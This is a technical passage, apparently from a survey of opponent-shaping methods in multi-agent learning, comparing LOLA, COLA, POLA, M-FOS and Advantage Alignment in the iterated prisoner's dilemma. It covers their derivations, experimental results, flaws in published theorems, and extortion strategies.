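Zhao and colleagues tested the idea in the iterated prisoner's dilemma with exact returns and 20 runs per setting. They encoded the policies as a table with one log-odds value per situation, as a neural network that takes both players' last moves as input, and as a "pre-conditioned" table whose log-odds have gone through an invertible linear transformation. One of each player's parameters controls how likely it is to cooperate after it cooperated and the other defected. The transformation subtracts twice that parameter from the log-odds in the other four situations. The pre-conditioned table can still express every policy that the plain table can.

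The settings of both algorithms were tuned, and the best results were kept. The cooperation probabilities below are for $f = 4/3$, which matches the standard prisoner's dilemma, and are averaged over runs and both agents.

| Rule | Encoding | First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat, for reference | | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Naive learning | table | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
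| LOLA | table | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| LOLA | neural network | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| LOLA | pre-conditioned | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Outer POLA | table | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| Outer POLA | neural network | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| Outer POLA | pre-conditioned | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.18 |

With a plain table, LOLA learns textbook tit-for-tat. With a neural network it mostly defects, and with the transformed table it learns nearly the reverse of tit-for-tat, cooperating only after the other player has exploited it (CD). The transformation probably explains this last result, because raising the special parameter lowers cooperation in four situations at once. Any pressure to defect in those four therefore raises the parameter, which also raises cooperation after CD.

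Outer POLA learns to reciprocate under all three encodings, though less sharply than LOLA does with a tabular policy. Its neural-network agents cooperate 45% of the time on average after being exploited. That average could combine runs that always retaliate with runs that rarely do. Zhao and colleagues counted a run as finding tit-for-tat if the agents earned more than 80% of the best joint reward and cooperated with probability below 0.65 after the opponent defected. They describe these thresholds as somewhat arbitrary, and the second is lenient.

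The gap between the rules depends on how attractive cooperation is. With a plain table, LOLA found tit-for-tat in every run at every $f$ above 1. With a neural network, it defected almost always at $f=1.1$, but at $f=1.6$ it cooperated 97% of the time after mutual cooperation. With the pre-conditioned table, LOLA never found tit-for-tat. Outer POLA's weakest result was with the pre-conditioned table at $f=1.1$, where it cooperated only 29% of the time after DC. Its invariance to parameterization is therefore approximate in practice, as expected, since it protects only one side of the calculation from changes in parameterization.

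A further experiment varied only how each agent modelled its opponent. The agents' own policies stayed plain tables, but each agent modelled the other's policy as a table, a neural network or a transformed table. Zhao and colleagues used a version of POLA that takes 100 to 200 penalised steps for the imagined opponent. LOLA did well with the neural network but failed with the transformed table, cooperating only 23% of the time even after mutual cooperation. POLA reciprocated with all three models. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the encoding has fairly little effect on the imagined opponent's step, since that step usually points towards defection in every situation, while the shaper's own update needs accurate second derivatives.

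POLA has more settings to tune than LOLA, and when returns have to be estimated from sampled games, each imagined step needs a new batch of games. The versions of POLA for full-history policies and for the Coin Game, a small grid world, are covered later with the larger environments. Like LOLA, POLA imagines an opponent that improves its own return without trying to shape anyone, so two POLA learners mispredict each other much as two LOLA learners do. COLA addresses this problem, but its consistency equations use gradients in parameter space, so its updates change with the encoding. Zhao and colleagues suggest an encoding-independent version of COLA as future work.

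## M-FOS and Advantage Alignment: shaping without imagined updates

LOLA, COLA and POLA differentiate through an imagined learning step by the opponent. They can look only one or a few steps ahead because the derivatives soon become unmanageable. M-FOS avoids the imagined step by training against an opponent that really learns, while Advantage Alignment replaces the opponent's learning with a formula for how an opponent chooses among its moves.

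### The meta-game

M-FOS treats the opponent's whole course of learning as a game, which Lu and colleagues call the meta-game. The ordinary matrix game is the "inner" game played within it. The meta-state consists of both players' current policies, the meta-action is the policy M-FOS will use in the next episode, and the meta-reward is the return M-FOS earns in that episode. Between episodes the opponent updates its policy by its own rule, and M-FOS treats this update as the environment's response to its last meta-action.

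In the matrix games a meta-episode lasts 100 learning steps, and training runs as follows:

1. Draw both inner policies at random.
2. Compute each player's return for one episode from the exact formula.
3. Let the opponent update its policy by its own learning rule.
4. Feed the two policies just played into the M-FOS network, which outputs M-FOS's next policy.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the meta-episode ends, then adjust the network's weights to increase the total return, and start again from step 1.

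Let $\mu_w$ be the network with weights $w$ and $f$ the opponent's learning rule. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} V^1(\theta^1_t, \theta^2_t)\Big], \qquad \theta^1_{t+1} \sim \mu_w(\cdot \mid \theta^1_t, \theta^2_t), \qquad \theta^2_{t+1} = f(\theta^1_t, \theta^2_t), \qquad T = 100.$$

M-FOS shapes its opponent through $f$, because the opponent's next policy depends on the policy M-FOS has just played. In the memory-one prisoner's dilemma, each policy consists of five numbers, so the network takes ten numbers as input and outputs a distribution over five-number policies.

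A longer horizon makes it worthwhile to give up payoff now for more later. In the simplified repeated prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, player 2 cooperates with the same probability $q$ in every round. With $q = 1/2$ and $\gamma = 0.96$, player 1 earns −1 per step in the current episode by always defecting and −1.52 by playing tit-for-tat. But the slope of player 2's per-step payoff in $q$ is −1 against always-defect and +0.92 against tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat earns player 1 0.52 less per step now but makes player 2 more cooperative in later episodes. Once $q$ has reached 0.9, defecting earns −0.2 per step until player 2 learns to stop cooperating. LOLA counts only the return after the opponent's next learning step, whereas M-FOS can learn when to switch between the two policies over the whole meta-episode.

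M-FOS can switch policies because its network reads the current policies before choosing the next one. Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* that if a shaper's policy stays the same throughout a meta-episode, the opponent can learn the best reply to it. In rock-paper-scissors, such a shaper can do no better than mix its three moves evenly.

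### What M-FOS can ignore and what it needs

M-FOS needs no access to the opponent's payoffs, gradients or learning rule, and it does not differentiate through the opponent's update. But in the matrix games it observes the opponent's policy directly. For the Coin Game, where the opponent is a neural network, Lu and colleagues built another version that observes only the games played in the last episode.

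The matrix-game version also relies on the opponent's next policy depending only on the two current policies. Lu and colleagues note that this holds for every opponent they tested. It would fail for an opponent whose optimiser keeps a running average of past gradients, because the next update would depend on that average and the meta-state doesn't include it.

The main requirement of M-FOS is a great deal of practice against the opponent. Every meta-episode starts with a fresh opponent, which is easy to arrange in a simulator and usually impossible with a real rival. One training batch for PPO, the gradient-based method described below, contains 4,096 meta-episodes, or 409,600 opponent updates. A meta-policy trained against naive learners has had no practice against LOLA, so Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS separately for each kind of opponent. The exact return formula makes this much training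 practical in matrix games, but it may be impractical in larger games. In *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping*, Fung, Wan and colleagues (2024) derived a bound on the necessary training that grows exponentially with the number of states and actions in the inner game.

### Two ways to train the meta-policy

Lu and colleagues trained the network in two ways, one of which was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method. PPO samples actions from the network's output distribution and makes an action more likely if it led to a better return than a second network, the critic, predicted. It also clips each update so that no action's probability changes too much at once. With PPO, they discounted meta-rewards by 0.99 per step, so a return at the end of a meta-episode counts for about 37% of one at the start.

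The other method, a genetic algorithm, uses no gradients. In each generation it adds random noise to the network's weights to make 2,048 variants, tests them, and builds the next generation from the best one. If every variant plays its full batch of 128 meta-episodes, one generation requires about 26 million opponent updates.

In the prisoner's dilemma, PPO found the better meta-policy against naive learners, and the genetic algorithm found the better one against LOLA. In their main results, Lu and colleagues report the better of the two scores for each opponent, so the M-FOS row in a table can combine both training methods. This favours M-FOS somewhat, because no other algorithm in those tables had two attempts. M-FOS's scores against itself come from PPO alone.

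### Meta-self-play

Two M-FOS agents can also train against each other, which Lu and colleagues call meta-self-play. M-FOS does not predict the other agent's learning rule, so it avoids the endless sequence of higher orders that COLA was built to avoid. Willi and colleagues accept that M-FOS is consistent in this sense, but add that the M-FOS paper does not study consistency specifically.

In meta-self-play, two M-FOS agents are independent learners in the meta-game, just as two naive learners are in the inner game. The result again depends heavily on where they start, and the meta-game may have several equilibria. Lu and colleagues based their remedy on the tracing procedure of the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, in which players start from a shared belief about how a rational player behaves and then repeatedly adjust to one another.

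In the M-FOS version, a parameter $\lambda$ gives the probability that an agent meets a naive learner instead of another M-FOS agent. Training starts at $\lambda = 1$, so the agent first learns to shape naive learners. Lu and colleagues then lower $\lambda$ to 0, slowly enough that the agents keep playing almost optimally against the current mix of opponents.

This schedule influences which equilibrium the agents reach, so the self-play score for M-FOS depends on both the algorithm and the schedule. Two agents trained only against naive learners might do much worse when they first play each other.

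### How Advantage Alignment derives its correction

Advantage Alignment modifies ordinary policy-gradient learning, in which an agent plays sampled games and makes the moves that turned out well more likely. Let $Q^i(s,a,b)$ be player $i$'s expected discounted return from state $s$ if player 1 now plays $a$ and player 2 plays $b$. Let $V^i(s)$ be the expected return from that state before either has moved. The difference

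$$A^i(s,a,b) = Q^i(s,a,b) - V^i(s)$$

is the advantage. It measures how much better than average this pair of moves is for player $i$. With $A^i_t$ for the advantage in round $t$, the ordinary policy gradient for player 1 is

$$\nabla_{\theta^1} V^1 = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t A^1_t\, \nabla_{\theta^1} \log \pi^1(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

Duque and colleagues add two assumptions about the opponent:

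1. It learns to maximise its own expected return.
2. It chooses each move $b$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta\, Q^2(s,b))$, where $Q^2(s,b)$ is the average of $Q^2(s,a,b)$ over player 1's possible moves. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the opponent favours its better moves.

Player 1's policy affects how much each of player 2's moves is worth to player 2. Under these assumptions, player 2 acts on those values, so player 1 can influence player 2's behaviour without modelling a learning step.

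First, since $\pi^2$ now depends on $\theta^1$, the gradient of $V^1$ gains a shaping term, $\sum_t \gamma^t A^1_t \nabla_{\theta^1} \log \pi^2(b_t \mid s_t)$.

The logarithm of $\pi^2$ equals $\beta Q^2(s,b)$ minus a normalising term that depends only on the state. Duque and colleagues drop the normalising term. This changes nothing on average, because player 1's advantage averages to zero in every state, although they describe it as an approximation. The shaping term becomes $\beta \sum_t \gamma^t A^1_t \nabla_{\theta^1} Q^2(s_t,b_t)$.

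Finally, player 1 affects $Q^2$ through its own later moves, so the policy gradient formula applies a second time, now with player 2's advantages. Grouping the terms by player 1's moves gives an ordinary policy gradient with a modified advantage:

$$A^*_t = A^1_t + \beta\gamma \Big(\sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A^1_k\Big) A^2_t.$$

The sum in brackets shows whether the game so far has gone better or worse than player 1 expected. It multiplies player 2's advantage in the current round. If the game has gone better than expected, player 1 becomes more likely to make moves that benefit player 2, and if it has gone worse, less likely.

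Suppose player 1's discounted past advantages sum to 0.5 and its current move comes with an advantage of −0.4 for player 2. With $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.96$, the correction is $0.96 \times 0.5 \times (-0.4) = -0.192$, which is added to player 1's own current advantage. If that advantage is 0.1, the total is −0.092 and the move becomes less likely. If it is 0.3, the total is 0.108 and the move becomes more likely, but by much less than without the correction.

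### The four sign cases

The correction is positive if its two factors have the same sign. Duque and colleagues name the four combinations:

| Player 1's past advantages | Player 2's current advantage | Name | Effect of the correction on player 1's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | cooperative | more likely |
| positive | negative | empathetic | less likely |
| negative | positive | vengeful | less likely |
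| negative | negative | spiteful | more likely |

According to *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), in the two cases with negative past advantages, the correction points opposite to the update that would increase the other agent's objective.

A hand calculation for the repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how these signs lead towards reciprocity. Suppose both players cooperate half the time whatever has happened, so each expects −1.5 per round. A round of mutual cooperation pays −1, which is an advantage of +0.5. Mutual defection gives −0.5, defecting against a cooperator +1.5, and cooperating with a defector −1.5. In the second round, averaged over player 2's move, player 1's cooperation is worth −0.5 to itself and +1 to player 2. With $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.96$, the modified advantage of cooperating in that round is:

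| First round (player 1's move first) | Past advantage | Correction | Modified advantage of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | +0.5 | +0.46 | −0.04 |
| CD | −1.5 | −1.38 | −1.88 |
| DC | +1.5 | +1.38 | +0.88 |
| DD | −0.5 | −0.46 | −0.96 |

An ordinary policy gradient would assign −0.5 to cooperation in all four rows. The correction raises this value when player 2 cooperated in the first round and lowers it when player 2 defected, which pushes the policy toward tit-for-tat. After mutual cooperation, the value is still negative at this weight and would become positive only if $\beta$ exceeded about 1.09.

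### Gaps between the derivation and the code

The correction depends on a sum over past rounds, so in a one-shot game it is always zero and Advantage Alignment learns exactly like an ordinary policy-gradient learner. This happens because one step in the derivation treats player 2's reward in the current round as independent of player 1's policy, although player 1's move helps determine that reward. The assumptions would allow some influence within a single round, but the formula leaves it out.

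The discounting of past advantages also looks like a mistake. When player 1's later move affects the value of player 2's earlier one, the combined discount depends only on the later round, which would leave the past advantages undiscounted. The extra discount factors appear when the published derivation changes the meaning of an index partway through. This has little practical effect, because the code of Duque and colleagues sums the past advantages without discounting and divides by $1+t$ in round $t$, which they found worked better.

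Although $\beta$ in theory describes the opponent, Duque and colleagues treat it as a weight to tune and set it to 0.3 for the prisoner's dilemma.

To compute $A^2_t$, the shaper needs a critic for the opponent as well as one for itself, and training that critic requires the opponent's rewards. The shaper does not need the opponent's policy parameters or learning rule. Access to the rewards is still an advantage, so when Duque and colleagues tested the rule on a bargaining game in which each player normally knows only its own valuations, they made all valuations public to keep the comparison with PPO fair. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) applies the rule with centralised training, after which each agent acts on its own.

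Because the correction changes only the advantage, $A^*_t$ can replace the usual advantage in PPO. Duque and colleagues call this version Proximal Advantage Alignment. Both versions need only first derivatives.

### The theorems about LOLA and LOQA

Duque and colleagues argue that earlier shaping rules already do something similar. Under their first theorem, LOLA's update is a policy gradient with a correction built from products of the two players' advantages. The theorem assumes that the gradients of $\log \pi^2(b \mid s)$ for all moves $b$ and states $s$ are orthonormal, meaning each has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others.

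No policy can satisfy this exactly. The action probabilities in any state sum to 1, so the gradients in that state, weighted by those probabilities, sum to zero, which is impossible for perpendicular vectors of length 1.

The proof also uses the wrong term. It multiplies the mixed derivative of $V^1$ by the gradient of $V^2$, which gives the anticipation term that the original LOLA leaves out. Swapping $V^1$ and $V^2$ gives the shaping term, and the result is closer to Advantage Alignment because it pairs the shaper's advantage in one round with the opponent's in the same or a later round. The theorem is best read as pointing out a similarity between the two algorithms. LOLA's shaping term combines the opponent's effect on the shaper's return with the shaper's effect on the opponent's, but the equation in the theorem is not LOLA's update.

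The second theorem concerns LOQA (Learning with Opponent Q-Learning Awareness; Aghajohari, Duque et al., 2024), the direct predecessor of Advantage Alignment. LOQA also assumes that the opponent chooses moves with probability proportional to their exponentiated values. Under that assumption, its shaping term is the same as Advantage Alignment's, except that each past advantage $A^1_k$ is multiplied by $1 - \tilde\pi^2(b_k \mid s_k)$, where $\tilde\pi^2$ is LOQA's estimate of the opponent's policy. This factor is the estimated probability that the opponent would have made a different move.

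This result follows from the two definitions. The two rules differ by a factor that varies from round to round, although Duque and colleagues describe it as a scalar. If the opponent made a move to which LOQA assigned 95% probability, the factor is 0.05 and the round hardly counts. In Advantage Alignment the round keeps its full weight, so the two rules can behave quite differently against an opponent whose play is nearly deterministic.

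### Does Advantage Alignment preserve Nash equilibria?

The third theorem states that Advantage Alignment preserves Nash equilibria, meaning that if the two policies form an equilibrium, the correction is zero and the update leaves them unchanged. The proof starts from the standard fact that, in equilibrium, all the moves a player sometimes makes have the same expected return, so each has zero advantage. This is true of the advantage of a player's own move, averaged over the other player's moves. But the correction uses joint advantages, which depend on both players' moves and need not be zero when players randomise.

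The stag hunt from the first section provides a counterexample. Suppose two players repeat the game and each hunts stag with probability 3/4 after every history. This is an equilibrium in which each player expects 3 per round. If both hunt stag in the first round, player 1 gets 4, an advantage of +1. In the second round player 2 gets 3.75 on average if player 1 hunts stag and 0.75 if player 1 hunts hare, so player 2's advantages are +0.75 and −2.25. With $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.96$, the corrections are +0.69 for stag and −2.07 for hare. Player 1's average advantage is zero for both moves, so the correction alone determines the update. The correction makes player 1 hunt stag more often after joint stag, and the policies leave the equilibrium.

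Using own-move advantages in the formula would not fix the theorem. Player 2's own-move advantage does not depend on player 1's move in that round, so it gives player 1 no reason to prefer one move to another. The correction would average to zero everywhere, leaving no shaping.

The claim does hold when neither player randomises, because only one pair of moves then occurs in each state, and its advantage is zero by definition. But this is true of any two deterministic policies, whether or not they form an equilibrium.

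LOLA's shaping term can push players away from a deterministic equilibrium, as it does in the Tandem game, whereas Advantage Alignment has no equivalent push there.

However, staying at an equilibrium is not always desirable. Mutual defection is an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and learners whose update rule preserved it perfectly could never leave it. In practice, Duque and colleagues add a bonus for random play, which probably helps keep learners from getting stuck there. Preserving an equilibrium is also a weaker property than converging to one. Letcher and colleagues proved local convergence for SOS, but Duque and colleagues prove nothing comparable for Advantage Alignment.

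### The five rules side by side

The rules differ most in what they need from the opponent and what they use computation for. *LOQA* points out that POLA may need more imagined steps in complex games, and each step lengthens the run and takes up memory until the program has differentiated through it. When POLA works from sampled games, it also needs a simulator, and Zhao and colleagues assumed full knowledge of the environment's dynamics. Advantage Alignment's runs on the prisoner's dilemma took 50 minutes on one Nvidia A100 GPU.

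| Rule | Access to the opponent | Horizon | Assumption about the opponent | Derivatives | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | payoffs, and policy parameters or a model of them | one learning step | takes a naive gradient step | second order | differentiating through the imagined step |
| COLA | payoffs and policy parameters | one learning step by each player | uses the matching consistent update | second order | training update networks for each game and look-ahead rate |
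| POLA | payoffs, and the policy or a model of it | one penalised update, approximated by one or more gradient steps | improves its own return while staying close to its current policy | second order | many gradient steps per update, and memory for the imagined ones |
| M-FOS | current policy in matrix games, past play in the Coin Game | 100 learning steps in matrix games | next update depends only on the current policies (matrix games) | first order with PPO, none with the genetic algorithm | 409,600 opponent updates per PPO batch, and separate training for each kind of opponent |
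| Advantage Alignment | moves and rewards during training | later rounds of the same episode | maximises its own return and chooses moves by exponentiated value | first order | a second critic |

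## Results in the iterated prisoner's dilemma

Scores in this section are payoffs per step, with −1 for constant mutual cooperation and −2 for constant mutual defection. Unless stated otherwise, players use memory-one policies, the discount factor is 0.96, and learners use exact returns. LOLA and M-FOS have been tested head-to-head against other learning rules. The memory-one experiments with COLA and POLA and the prisoner's dilemma experiment with Advantage Alignment only report agents trained with others that use the same rule. POLA's memory-one policies are covered above, with the parameterization experiment.

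### LOLA against itself and against naive learners

Foerster and colleagues trained 50 pairs of naive learners and 50 pairs of LOLA learners, first with exact gradients and then with gradients estimated from batches of 4,000 sampled games.

| Pair | Gradients | Tit-for-tat | Payoff per step (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two naive learners | exact | 20.8% | −1.98 (0.14) |
| Two LOLA learners | exact | 81.0% | −1.06 (0.19) |
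| Two naive learners | estimated | 20.0% | −1.98 (0.00) |
| Two LOLA learners | estimated | 66.4% | −1.17 (0.34) |

LOLA pairs with exact gradients earn almost as much as constant cooperators, and most of them retaliate as tit-for-tat does. If player 1 defects while player 2 cooperates, then in the next round player 1 usually cooperates and player 2 usually defects. With estimated gradients, the average payoff falls to −1.17 and the spread between runs nearly doubles.

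The tit-for-tat percentages are harder to interpret than the payoffs. Foerster and colleagues describe them as the probability that the agents play tit-for-tat, but they can't be the share of runs that ended with two tit-for-tat players. The naive learners with estimated gradients scored 20%, even though they earned −1.98 with no measurable variation between runs, which means practically all of them ended up defecting. Defectors therefore seem to score about 20% on this measure, so LOLA's 81% should be compared with 20% rather than zero.

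These results also depend on the plain-table encoding, as the experiments of Zhao and colleagues showed.

Foerster and colleagues also paired agents with different learning rules to test whether an agent has a reason to adopt LOLA. They included second-order LOLA, which assumes its opponent is an ordinary LOLA learner. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | Naive learner | LOLA | Second-order LOLA |
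|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive learner** | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 | −1.46, −1.46 |
| **LOLA** | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 | −1.14, −1.17 |

An agent earns more with LOLA than with naive learning against either type of opponent. Switching from naive learning to LOLA raises its payoff from −1.99 to −1.28 against a naive learner, and from −1.54 to −1.04 against a LOLA learner. A naive learner also earns more against LOLA (−1.54) than against another naive learner (−1.99), but less than the LOLA agent it faces (−1.28).

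The extra level of reasoning in second-order LOLA does not improve its results. Against LOLA, it earns −1.17, compared with −1.04 for ordinary LOLA, and its opponent also earns less. Against naive learners, it does worse than ordinary LOLA (−1.46 versus −1.28), perhaps because it models them as shapers.

Foerster and colleagues concluded that two LOLA learners form a stable pair among local, gradient-based rules. The evidence is narrow, since their table compares LOLA with only one simpler rule and one more elaborate version of LOLA. They also suggested testing LOLA against opponents that search globally for ways to exploit it, and M-FOS later provided such a test.

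LOLA also took part in a round-robin tournament with four older learning algorithms: a naive Q-learner, a joint-action Q-learner, policy hill-climbing and WoLF ("Win or Learn Fast"), which changes its learning rate depending on whether it is winning. Each pair played 1,000 episodes of 200 rounds, and LOLA had the highest average return.

### COLA at a low and a high look-ahead rate

Willi and colleagues trained pairs of COLA agents at two look-ahead rates, which were also the agents' learning rates. At a rate of 0.03, the agents learned to defect, as did agents using every other rule in the comparison. At 1.0, they learned a noisy form of tit-for-tat and came close to the best possible total payoff.

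The simplified game in the section on LOLA helps explain the difference. In that game, a shaper that uses ordinary discounted returns and adjusts the probabilities directly starts to reward cooperation once its look-ahead rate exceeds 1/200. Adjusting log-odds instead weakens the shaping term by a factor of 16 when all probabilities are one half, so the threshold rises to about 0.08. The rate of 0.03 is below this threshold and 1.0 is far above it. The estimate is rough because COLA's update differs from LOLA's and a memory-one opponent has more than one probability to adjust.

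At the higher rate of 1.0, exact LOLA, Taylor LOLA and SOS all learned tit-for-tat without COLA's noise. Higher-order LOLA diverged, and Competitive Gradient Descent, which has no shaping term, ended in mutual defection. Cooperation in this game therefore doesn't require better prediction of a fellow shaper, though it apparently requires some form of shaping.

COLA's noisy tit-for-tat does not show that shapers who predict each other perfectly would play this way. Its consistency loss at this rate was still about 1, so its learned update functions only approximately solve the consistency equations. They also differ considerably from LOLA's updates. Willi and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 when two updates point in the same direction, and found 0.97 at a rate of 0.03 and 0.73 at a rate of 1.0. The noise in the policy could come from the approximation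 error, from consistency itself, or from both.

### Advantage Alignment with the full history

Duque and colleagues tested Advantage Alignment on the 16-round game, with recurrent policies that receive the whole history. They trained the policies in batches of 2,048 games, using self-play and a buffer of up to 10,000 agents saved earlier in the same run.

On average over 10 random seeds, the resulting agents were likely to cooperate after rounds in which tit-for-tat would cooperate and unlikely to cooperate after rounds in which it would defect. Duque and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently reach a policy resembling tit-for-tat.

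This is weaker evidence than the LOLA and M-FOS results. It describes behaviour only in terms of the previous round, although the networks can remember much more, so an agent that retaliates for three rounds and one that forgives at once could look similar after averaging. Duque and colleagues also give no payoffs for this game, and they report matches against other learning rules only in larger environments. The result shows that Advantage Alignment can find reciprocity in self-play, but not how much it would earn against a naive learner. POLA also learns to reciprocate with full-history policies, as a later section describes.

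### M-FOS head to head

Lu and colleagues ran a round-robin tournament with 100 learning steps per match and repeated each experiment 10 times. The tournament included naive learners, LOLA and M-MAML, their own baseline. M-MAML is trained to find a good starting policy, then learns like a naive learner during the match. Its starting policies were close to tit-for-tat. All the other learners started from random policies.

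The table combines the two players' scores for each match, with the row player's first.

| | M-FOS | Naive learner | LOLA | M-MAML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **M-FOS** | −1.01, −1.01 | −0.51, −2.14 | −0.73, −2.09 | −0.67, −1.86 |
| **Naive learner** | | −1.98, −1.98 | −1.52, −1.30 | −1.28, −1.25 |
| **LOLA** | | | −1.09, −1.09 | −1.04, −1.15 |
| **M-MAML** | | | | −1.17, −1.17 |

In the match between LOLA and a naive learner, the payoffs were −1.30 and −1.52, almost the same as the −1.28 and −1.54 in the experiments of Foerster and colleagues. Jakob Foerster co-wrote both papers, so the second result confirms the first but is not fully independent of it.

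M-FOS is the only algorithm in the table that scores above −1, the payoff from mutual cooperation, and it does so against every opponent except itself. LOLA earns −1.30 against a naive learner, even though Lu and colleagues gave it a perfect model of that learner's update. They suspect the cause is LOLA's one-step horizon.

### The two training methods gave different results

The M-FOS row shows the better of the PPO and genetic-algorithm scores for each opponent. The appendix to the M-FOS paper gives both.

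| M-FOS against | PPO: M-FOS, opponent | Genetic algorithm: M-FOS, opponent | Main table uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51, −2.14 | −0.745, −1.69 | PPO |
| LOLA | −1.03, −1.02 | −0.73, −2.09 | genetic algorithm |
| M-MAML | −0.84, −1.52 | −0.67, −1.86 | genetic algorithm |
| M-FOS | −1.01, −1.01 | not run | PPO |

With PPO, M-FOS and LOLA cooperate, and LOLA finishes 0.01 ahead. M-FOS exploits LOLA only when it uses the genetic algorithm.

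Lu and colleagues say that M-FOS scores above mutual cooperation against every opponent but itself, and the genetic algorithm achieves this without PPO. They also say that M-FOS pushes both naive learners and LOLA below the payoff from mutual defection, but this takes both methods, since PPO does it only to naive learners and the genetic algorithm only to LOLA.

Lu and colleagues don't explain why the methods differ, but the reason may be that they search in different ways. If cooperation with LOLA is a local optimum, PPO's small steps would keep returning to it, while the genetic algorithm's large random changes could jump past it. This would also fit the original LOLA result, in which second-order LOLA, a gradient-based rule, found no way to exploit LOLA, whereas a broader search found one. But the experiments don't test this explanation, and it doesn't account for PPO's better result against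 naive learners.

The genetic algorithm's result still counts against LOLA for someone choosing between learning rules, since one successful exploiter is enough to show that LOLA can be exploited, even if PPO did not find the exploit. The result is weaker evidence of how often a LOLA agent would meet such an exploiter, because training one took a great many practice matches against LOLA.

### What extortion is

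Lu and colleagues describe some of what M-FOS learned as extortion, a kind of strategy Press and Dyson discovered in 2012. According to *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, Press and Dyson first proved that a player whose moves depend only on the previous round can enforce a linear relation between the two players' payoffs. A player using an extortion strategy sets this relation to take the larger share of any gain over mutual defection, while the opponent still earns more by cooperating than by defecting.

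A simple example is a player who cooperates with probabilities 0.8, 0, 0.8 and 0 after CC, CD, DC and DD. This player plays a slightly unreliable tit-for-tat, returning cooperation 80% of the time and always defecting after the other player defects.

Against an opponent that always cooperates, the player cooperates in 80% of rounds and defects in 20%. The payoffs are:

- Extortioner: $0.8 \times (-1) + 0.2 \times 0 = -0.8$.
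- Full cooperator: $0.8 \times (-1) + 0.2 \times (-3) = -1.4$.

The extortioner gains 1.2 and the cooperator 0.6 relative to the mutual-defection payoff of −2. The ratio of these gains, 2, is the extortion factor, usually written $\chi$. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* defines $\chi$ as the amount the extortioner's long-term payoff rises when the other player's rises by 1.

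The ratio doesn't depend on the opponent's strategy. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. When the opponent cooperates, it loses 1 and expects to gain $0.8 \times 2 = 1.6$ in the next round, a net gain of 0.6. The extortioner gains 2 and expects to lose 0.8 in the next round, a net gain of 1.2. The extortioner therefore gains twice as much as the opponent each time the opponent cooperates. For example, an opponent that cooperates at random half the time gets −1.7 and the extortioner gets −1.4, which are gains of 0.3 and 0.6.

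The opponent's best reply is to cooperate in every round, since each cooperation yields a net 0.6. If the opponent defects forever, both players get −2, which hurts the extortioner more. The threat works only because the extortioner's policy is fixed.

If the extortioner returned cooperation every time, each player would gain 1 from the other's cooperation, and the extortion factor would be 1. In this sense, *The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks* treats tit-for-tat as the limiting case of extortion. At the other extreme, if the extortioner returned cooperation only slightly more than half the time, the opponent would gain almost nothing by cooperating, but a patient, rational opponent would still cooperate.

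Press and Dyson's general recipe covers strategies that also take the player's own last move into account. Write the extortioner's payoffs after CC, CD, DC and DD as $r^1 = (-1,-3,0,-2)$ and the opponent's as $r^2 = (-1,0,-3,-2)$. The extortioner chooses its four probabilities so that

$$(p_{CC}-1,\; p_{CD}-1,\; p_{DC},\; p_{DD}) = \phi\,\big[(r^1+2) - \chi\,(r^2+2)\big]$$

for some small positive number $\phi$. With $\chi = 2$, the bracket equals $(-1,-5,4,0)$, and $\phi = 0.2$ gives the policy above.

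The left side is the change in the extortioner's probability of cooperating from one round to the next, counting the earlier probability as 1 if the extortioner has just cooperated and 0 if it has just defected. Over a long game these changes average to zero, because a probability can't keep rising or falling. The right side must then also average to zero, so the average payoffs satisfy $V^1 + 2 = \chi\,(V^2+2)$. With a discount factor of 0.96, the first round has a weight of 0.04, so the relation holds only approximately. For the example policy the error is at most about 0.2.

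Extortion also works on people, at least under some conditions. The experiments in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* paired human subjects with computer players. When the game was long enough and the subjects knew they were playing a computer, extortionate strategies earned more than generous ones, and more than half of the extortionate players had average scores above the mutual cooperation payoff.

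### M-FOS as an extortioner

M-FOS's extortion is clearest against an opponent that always plays a best response. Lu and colleagues built such an opponent, which sees M-FOS's next policy in advance and takes a thousand gradient steps to find the best response to it. M-FOS scored −0.71 against this learner, and the two agents' payoffs fell close to a straight line that favoured M-FOS, as they would under an extortion strategy.

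A player that cooperates with probability 0.71 after its opponent cooperates, and never after its opponent defects, earns −0.71 against a full cooperator. The cooperator earns about −1.58, which gives an extortion factor of about 3. Lu and colleagues did not report the opponent's score in the match where M-FOS earned −0.71, so applying the −1.58 and the factor of 3 to that match assumes that M-FOS used such a policy.

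A player that always defects gets at least −2, so an opponent that plays a best reply never gets less. This limits the exploiting player to −0.5, which requires mutual cooperation in half the rounds and exploitation in the other half.

### How a naive learner ends up below mutual defection

Against a naive learner, M-FOS with PPO scored −0.51, almost exactly at that ceiling. The naive learner scored −2.14, less than it could have earned by always defecting. An opponent that responds well would not score that low against an extortion strategy.

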